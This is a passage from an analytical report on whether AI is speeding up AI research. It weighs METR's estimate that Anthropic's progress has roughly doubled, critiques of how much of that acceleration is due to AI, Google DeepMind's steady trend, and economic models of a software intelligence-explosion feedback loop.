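P-Zero's result is compatible with the rejected papers. The agents in that study proposed sensible hypotheses but were bad at deciding when an experiment was big enough to rule one out and when to start again. A model could match experts on short questions with definite answers and still make these decisions badly over six days. Opus 5 may also simply have better taste than Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 in the same way, which should help settle the question.

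Fable introduced new ideas in the image-classifier contest, which is another sign of progress. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't add any to the best existing solution, so they started from an older one and improved it mostly by shortening the training schedule. Again, though, this was a task whose results could be graded by timing them.

Anthropic has published evidence from its own research instead of from tests. Lifland and colleagues describe a company graph of the percentage of its R&D tasks at each level of automation over time. They extrapolated the graph and estimated that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in late 2027. At roughly that level of ability, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

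A graph of real work avoids the main weakness of small tests, which is that they may not resemble the job. But a count of tasks gives little weight to rare, important decisions. Suppose the project on easy examples involves 40 pieces of code and three decisions about what to try next. An AI that writes all the code and makes none of the decisions has automated 93% of the tasks, but the project still can't proceed without a researcher. The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. If tasks that are hard to grade come last, as Erdil and colleagues expect, the curve will flatten before it reaches full automation.

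### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Some of AI's most impressive research in 2026 has been in mathematics. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, whose written version is 1,147 pages long (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems.

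Finding a long proof must involve some taste. A computer can check a finished proof but not whether a half-finished strategy is worth pursuing, so a system that succeeds has made many good choices without being told at each step whether they were right. This is the best reason to expect success in mathematics to carry over to AI research.

However, a proof checker makes bad choices much less harmful. Suppose that one idea in a thousand is right. If agents try a thousand ways to prove a theorem, the checker will reject the 999 that fail, however bad they are. But suppose the ideas are new training methods, and experiments wrongly show an improvement for 5% of the bad ones. A thousand experiments will then produce about 50 false successes and at most one real one. Somebody has to repeat all of these, probably with larger models, to find out which is real. A researcher with good taste would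 have left most of the 999 bad ideas untested.

The mathematicians' question was also fixed in advance. Once a computer has checked a proof, people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. The physicists OpenAI appointed affirmed the computer-checked version of the Yang–Mills proof while the written one was still unreleased. No such computer check exists for a paper about the personas of language models. David Africa, who reviewed the agent's attempt at one, complained that its heavy hedging often made it hard to see what the agent had done and found.

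AI models don't improve evenly across mathematics and other subjects either. GPT-6 Astra, the model that mistook its own token limit for a discovery, is an example. In September, it set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the Epoch Capabilities Index but scored 164 on the software part, behind Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

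Some AI research resembles mathematics, because a computer can check whether one number has improved. In a contest that Prime Intellect set up, AI agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They start from a method that takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tasks of this type on which agents have outperformed human experts.

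A lot therefore depends on how much AI progress can come from improving numbers like these. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such work to speed up narrow improvements, especially in efficiency, but not to produce explosive progress. Their study is less definite, and says that nobody on the team knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If companies can turn most of their research into well-defined targets, agents with mediocre taste could do most of it, and the rejected papers would matter much less. But choosing targets that lead to better AI also takes taste.

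### Can more experiments make up for weaker taste?

Agents work quickly and don't get tired, so perhaps they could try everything instead of making hard choices about what to try. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* argues that AI with worse taste than the best researchers can still find improvements if it has better tools, such as programs that show more clearly what is happening during training. There is also some experimental support for trying many things. On *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research, agents that explored a broad range of ideas did better than agents that pursued a few in depth.

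The usual reply is that experiments need chips, and AI companies have few idle ones. Suppose a team has 3,000 hours of chip time. Ideas work 20% of the time when a researcher with strong taste picks them, and 5% of the time when an agent with weak taste does. As before, an experiment on a useless idea looks like a success 5% of the time.

| | Experiments | Chip-hours for each | Chance of at least one working idea | False successes expected |
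|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong taste | 5 | 600 | 67% | 0.2 |
| Weak taste | 5 | 600 | 23% | 0.2 |
| Weak taste, smaller experiments | 20 | 150 | 64% | 1.0 |

With four times as many experiments, the agent is almost as likely as the researcher to try something that works. But it has enough chip time for them only if each one is a quarter of the size, and it should expect about as many false successes as real ones. The actual number of false successes would probably be higher, since smaller experiments are usually noisier. To run 20 experiments of the original size, the agent would need 12,000 hours of chip time.

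Agents could raise the limit on the number of experiments somewhat, because they are good at making programs faster. If they halved the computing power that each experiment needs, the team could run twice as many. Trying everything works well for ideas that agents can test reliably on a small model in a few minutes. It works worst for methods that behave differently in large models, because then small experiments can't show which ideas are worth testing in large ones.

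A shortage of chips also can't explain all the failures so far. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could have paid for far more work than they did, and had instructions to keep exploring, but they gave up on their best ideas after a few small experiments. Better software around the model could force an agent to test more ideas, or to repeat an experiment before rejecting an idea, but the agent would still have to decide which negative results to believe.

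## Has AI already sped up AI research?

Estimating the speed of research from code counts, surveys and trial projects requires guessing how the parts of research fit together. Another approach is to check whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. METR tried this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind, where AI also writes most of the code, had reported no significant speed-up.

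### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people into the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

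Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR describing its access to Anthropic as unprecedented. That access included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x. Some news coverage left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. For instance, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) says that Anthropic was developing its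 AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before METR published. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its own findings depended on it. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz infers that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

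### From benchmark scores to 1.9x

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices place models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets an ability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

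Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50% on it, and a model with an ability of 165 should score 82%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same steepness, the second model should score only 38%. The index can therefore keep rising after models reach the maximum score on older benchmarks, as long as it includes harder ones. Anthropic's version includes many private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

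METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15. By METR's estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as would previously have taken 23 months.

The result changes a good deal with the choice of models and method:

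| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| All developers' models included | 1.4x |
| An earlier estimate without the newest internal models | About 1.7x |
| dprkay's version, with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos | 1.63x |
| The same, with the faster pace starting ten weeks later | 1.69x |

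The 95% interval accounts for noise in the data under one method. Changing the method gives estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and the lower end would mean hardly any acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4x when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic itself is moving.

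If a one-off improvement lifted the scores in spring 2026, a single line through the whole year will be too steep, and the lasting change in pace will be nearer 1.6x or 1.7x. dprkay finds it hard not to assume such a jump, because Claude Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay's combination of a jump and a steeper slope fits the points quite well, but so do several other shapes, because there are few points and the error bars are large. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2x.

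### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. By this simple reckoning, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x.

METR was most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress, because it had Anthropic's figures for training compute. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute, their product, grew 16-fold. Doubling that pace means growing 16-fold twice in a year, or 256-fold. For training compute alone to explain this, it would have had to grow 64-fold a year instead of fourfold.

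That leaves better algorithms, data and training methods, but people could have found those without AI's help. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a similar statement that Anthropic had made about Mythos Preview in the spring. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the weaker models of the time. It gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advance itself secret.

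Hiring may have contributed too. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. A third researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Cotra reports that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, so the public can't tell how METR weighed these comments against the rest. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the project or see the unredacted version.

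The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change then, but it rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

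The first half of this account is well supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models. The second half is harder to assess. It fits METR's view that something besides AI was a factor in late 2025, and it would explain why including other developers' models weakens the result. But similar bends in two graphs can have different causes, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't.

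More data should help show why Anthropic's progress accelerated. If Anthropic was catching up with a method OpenAI already had, its progress should settle at the new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models get better, at least until something else limits it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year.

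### Faster researchers need more chips

Karthik Tadepalli accepts METR's 80% for the sake of argument, but thinks it combines the effect of AI itself with the effect of the extra R&D compute that a company adds when its researchers get faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from R&D compute. Denain and Wu explain that before the final training run, a company also uses compute to run experiments, generate synthetic data, and train models that it never releases.

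Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company responds with *K* times as much R&D compute, the result is

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*.

Progress becomes *K* times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% of the acceleration to AI and 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% to R&D compute. METR had already assigned the other 20% to other causes.

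With a total acceleration of 1.9x and the same logarithmic shares, AI alone contributes 1.9^0.44, or about 1.33x. R&D compute contributes 1.26x and everything else 1.14x. The three factors multiply to 1.9x.

The 44% depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic actually added. If AI made researchers twice as fast, the split would be:

| R&D compute, relative to its old trend | AI's part of the joint effect | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
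|---|---|---|
| 2x | 55% | 44% |
| 1.41x | 71% | 57% |
| 1.24x | 80% | 64% |
| Unchanged | 100% | 80% |

Tadepalli's argument for the top row is economic. If each extra hour of chip time costs the same as the last, a company gets the most from its money by increasing R&D compute in proportion to its researchers' speed. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written account of the argument, covers the objections Tadepalli considers.

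The cost of additional compute probably rises as Anthropic adds more, because it has to buy more chips or take them from training and from paying customers, and each gets harder the more it does so. Rising costs would lead Anthropic to add less compute, so AI would deserve more of the credit. But Tadepalli calculates that an 80:20 split of the credit between AI and compute would require the cost of additional compute to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, so that a shortage of one makes the other much less useful, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

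Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. That would explain an 80:20 split only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, since deciding who gets the chips is among the most important choices an AI company makes.

A third way to defend METR's number would be to raise labour's exponent. At 0.9, AI would account for 72% of the acceleration even with fully proportional compute. However, in a Cobb-Douglas model, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget between inputs in proportion to their exponents, so an exponent of 0.9 would mean spending nine times as much on research staff as on R&D compute. Epoch AI's estimates, which Tadepalli cites, show staff costing less than R&D compute. That suggests a labour exponent below 0.5, which would reduce AI's share further. An exponent of 0.4, for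 example, would give AI 32%.

Researchers' comments to METR also fit Tadepalli's account. One said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, and Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can buy or reassign more.

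None of this measures R&D compute, though. Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown fast. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. But the total includes final training runs and serving customers, and growth at a constant fourfold rate wouldn't explain why progress sped up. Tadepalli's explanation holds only if R&D compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate their computing power. A few years of such figures from Anthropic would show whether growth in R&D compute sped up.

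Even if Tadepalli is right about the chips, METR's 80% could still be closer to the right answer if the question is what would have happened without coding agents. If Anthropic bought the extra R&D compute only because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI caused both parts of the acceleration, the faster researchers and the extra chips. Tadepalli's 44% is what AI would have contributed if the chips had stayed on their old trend. That figure may be more useful for deciding what to regulate, since it suggests that limits on R&D compute, which Tadepalli favours, would slow progress considerably.

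The extra compute also affects how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra's rough 10x figure for researcher uplift is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models, but it assumes that R&D compute stays on its old trend. If compute rises in proportion, an initial uplift of 2x to 3x is enough, which fits Kwa's mid-2026 estimate of about 2.5x much better. This supports Tadepalli indirectly, but only weakly, because Kwa counted only the benefit of coding agents and Anthropic has had stronger models since.

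### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

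By September, AI was completing 91.3% of the company's code changes, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网. But only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

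The 88% figure shows that people were still involved in most changes, but not how much of the work they did. A change counts as non-autonomous after three short messages, even if the AI wrote every line. It can also count as autonomous when a person supplied the idea that made it work, as long as they gave only two rounds of instructions.

On November 29, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, that seemed to contradict the October findings. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing abilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI was helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training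 data and fix bugs. Kavukcuoglu credited this help with better models and a faster schedule, but didn't claim the process ran without people.

Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, much faster than its usual pace. This is weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release versions more often without its best model improving any faster. The October findings probably deserve more weight than the remarks, because the remarks came from an executive promoting new products and the findings were less flattering.

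The two statements could both be true, however, because a company has to do more and more work to keep progress steady as the easy ideas run out. If AI supplied much of that additional work at Google DeepMind, it could be a major factor in recent gains even though the pace of progress stayed the same. Checking this would require an estimate of how fast the company would be progressing now without AI, because comparing today's pace with last year's can't show AI's contribution.

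Google DeepMind's result still makes it harder to treat Anthropic's experience as typical. AI writes the great majority of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic found that its models' abilities were improving faster than before. Anthropic may use agents better, or direct them at more valuable research. Its researchers may also have found an improvement without AI's help that Google DeepMind already had or hasn't yet discovered. The results could also differ because each company chose the benchmarks for its own index.

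### When does a speed-up count as dramatic?

Anthropic has a policy that makes the size of the speed-up matter in practice. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra summarizes its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
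- The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic and METR had disagreed about the evidence for such judgements before. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field was very low. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

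According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its next risk report, in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company again rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because the best task-based tests could no longer show improvement.

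METR had also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97x acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

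The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which made a close call look like a clear one. Nobody can measure research speed well enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

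In early November, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't quite follow from METR's central figures. The observed pace was 1.9x, and AI alone accounted for about 1.7x, or about 1.3x by Tadepalli's method. Tadepalli's objection bears directly on the second condition, which distinguishes AI's contribution from faster growth in compute. But that condition requires only that the increase be *plausibly* due to AI, and METR's evidence easily supports that.

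On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one, so Anthropic could say this without claiming that its current models had already doubled the pace of its research.

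## Would automated programming start a feedback loop?

If AI speeds up a company's research, the company's next model arrives sooner and may speed up the research again. The mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version of this in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, better than any person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and point out that the explosion may not follow. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a better designer may progress no faster than the old one did.

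In a software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms behind AI, and the improved AI then does the same work faster. Sceptics have often objected that AI would also need better chips, which take years to design and manufacture. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in response that better training methods, data and model designs could make AI far more capable on existing chips.

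The AI workforce could be enormous. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person a working day, so the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models and that no chips are used to serve customers.

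### One speed-up or many?

A large workforce would speed up AI research, but the research wouldn't necessarily keep getting faster. Economists often describe the difference with a formula like this:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*).

Here *S* is the quality of AI software, *R* is research input and *c* is a constant. Doubling the research input multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*. Doubling software quality while research input stays the same divides the growth rate by 2^*β*, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

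If *λ* and *β* both equal 1, a new tool that doubles research input once makes software improve twice as fast at first, but growth is back to its old rate by the time software quality has doubled. Growth can keep accelerating only if better software keeps adding research input.

It could do that if AI did all the research. Suppose that doubling software quality doubles the amount of AI labour, and that labour is the only input. Then *R* is proportional to *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*). This rises as *S* rises only if *λ* is larger than *β*, so the condition for acceleration is

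*λ*/*β* > 1.

Research also needs R&D compute. In Greenblatt's formula, research input is labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*), with *a* equal to 0.55. If compute is fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies research input by only 2^*a*, and the condition becomes

*aλ*/*β* > 1.

This can reverse the answer. The table uses *β* = 1 and *λ* = 1.5, and assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes six months:

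| | Labour is the only input | Compute is fixed and *a* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*/*β* or *aλ*/*β* | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.71 times | 1.13 times |
| Time for ten doublings | 20 months | 9 years |

In the middle column, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. That can't happen, because software will eventually approach physical limits and *λ*/*β* will fall below 1. Nobody knows how much AI could improve before then. In the right-hand column, software still improves a thousandfold, but more and more slowly unless the company buys more chips.

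### How quickly do good ideas run out?

Researchers can estimate *λ*/*β* without knowing either number. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research input must have exactly offset ideas getting harder to find. In that case, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses about 2.5-fold annual growth in the efficiency of AI models and 2.4-fold growth in research staff. Dividing the logarithms gives 1.07, so doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho:

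| Field | Central estimate of *λ*/*β* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Efficiency of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Eth and Davidson's own range was 1 to 4.

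Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research and get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

That calculation leaves out limits on compute by design. If compute is fixed and labour's exponent is 0.55, the same estimates give an *aλ*/*β* of 0.76, and each doubling takes 18% longer than the one before. The 17-month figure also depends on a *λ* of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. That value is surprisingly high, because extra researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. With *λ* = 1 and the same ratio, progress would still accelerate, but each doubling would take 82% as long as the last.

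The data are weak in several other ways. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. R&D compute was growing too, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from the extra compute. Most estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs trained models. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which could make the true figure higher.

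Even the basic rate of improvement is uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of a given level of AI performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

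### Would automating the coding be enough?

The condition *λ*/*β* > 1 assumes that AI can do all the research. If AI takes over only the coding, the loop soon stops. Once coding is instant, a better model can't make it any faster, so further improvements in software no longer add research input.

Tadepalli's model makes this precise. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does with each unit of computing power. Suppose AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, and has unlimited computing power for them. Research output still can't exceed

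(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

times what people would produce alone, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is zero, this is the formula Brooks used for programming tools. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Ceiling if *σ* = 0 | Ceiling if *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 5.9x |
| 75% | 4x | 35x |
| 90% | 10x | 366x |

If coding is half of AI research, automating it could multiply research output by two to six. That would be a huge gain for any company, but it would happen only once and would shrink as ideas became harder to find.

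Coding agents can also create a smaller loop by making AI cheaper to run. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. But this kind of progress can run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level programs that already use chips at 50% efficiency can improve only twofold. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts" where results are easy to check, followed by slowdowns when the parts that AI can't improve become the main constraint.

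Automated programming alone would therefore be very unlikely to sustain a feedback loop. AI would also have to take over a growing share of the other research tasks, though it might not have to do all of them. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough and AI's efficiency grows fast enough. Increasing AI's share without improving its efficiency would not sustain the loop either, because the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

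Tadepalli measures the capability requirement with a ratio like *λ*/*β*, which also has to exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so capability looks less likely than efficiency to hold the loop back. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of the model's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it reflects only the spread of the published estimates.

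The capability estimate probably overstates how much research AI can automate. It is based on METR's time horizons and assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. That assumption is less likely to hold for choosing experiments and interpreting results than for the well-specified tasks METR uses. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

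### R&D compute

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and R&D compute. If it is above 1, enough AI labour can replace experiments, and progress accelerates when *λ*/*β* > 1. If it is exactly 1, progress accelerates when *aλ*/*β* > 1. If it is below 1 and compute is fixed, research input eventually reaches a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

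They tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute replace each other easily.

But the experiments also got bigger. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best one, the relevant price is that of a whole experiment, which rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation allowed for this and gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

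The two calculations support opposite conclusions about the loop, and neither is reliable. They use only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption weakens the second calculation most, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, although the two figures may define research differently.

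One reply is that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute. Forethought notes that this has happened throughout the history of AI. But if a company uses the same algorithms to train a more capable model, experiments on models of that kind need more compute, and the company can't run any more of them than before. A better reply is that researchers may learn to predict a large model's behaviour from a small one's. If they could rely on experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already make some such predictions, and that AI labour could improve the methods.

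Some ideas may be impossible to test this way because they help only large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small gains otherwise. If most future improvements are similar, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could discover excellent algorithms that their company can't yet benefit from.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled is some evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps unless training compute also grows faster, as Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report*. But Davidson still finds it "very plausible" that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling can't rule that out.

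### Taste, training time and data

Agents with weak research taste would waste experiments on bad ideas, which would have a similar effect to a shortage of chips. Running more copies of the agents may not solve this, so the loop may also need agents that are better at choosing experiments. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

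AI seems to be getting better at short research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. The longer research projects described earlier, where agents gave up too soon, are a harder test. If research taste keeps improving with general ability, the need for it will only delay the loop. If taste instead depends on feedback from large experiments, it will improve only as fast as the company can run them.

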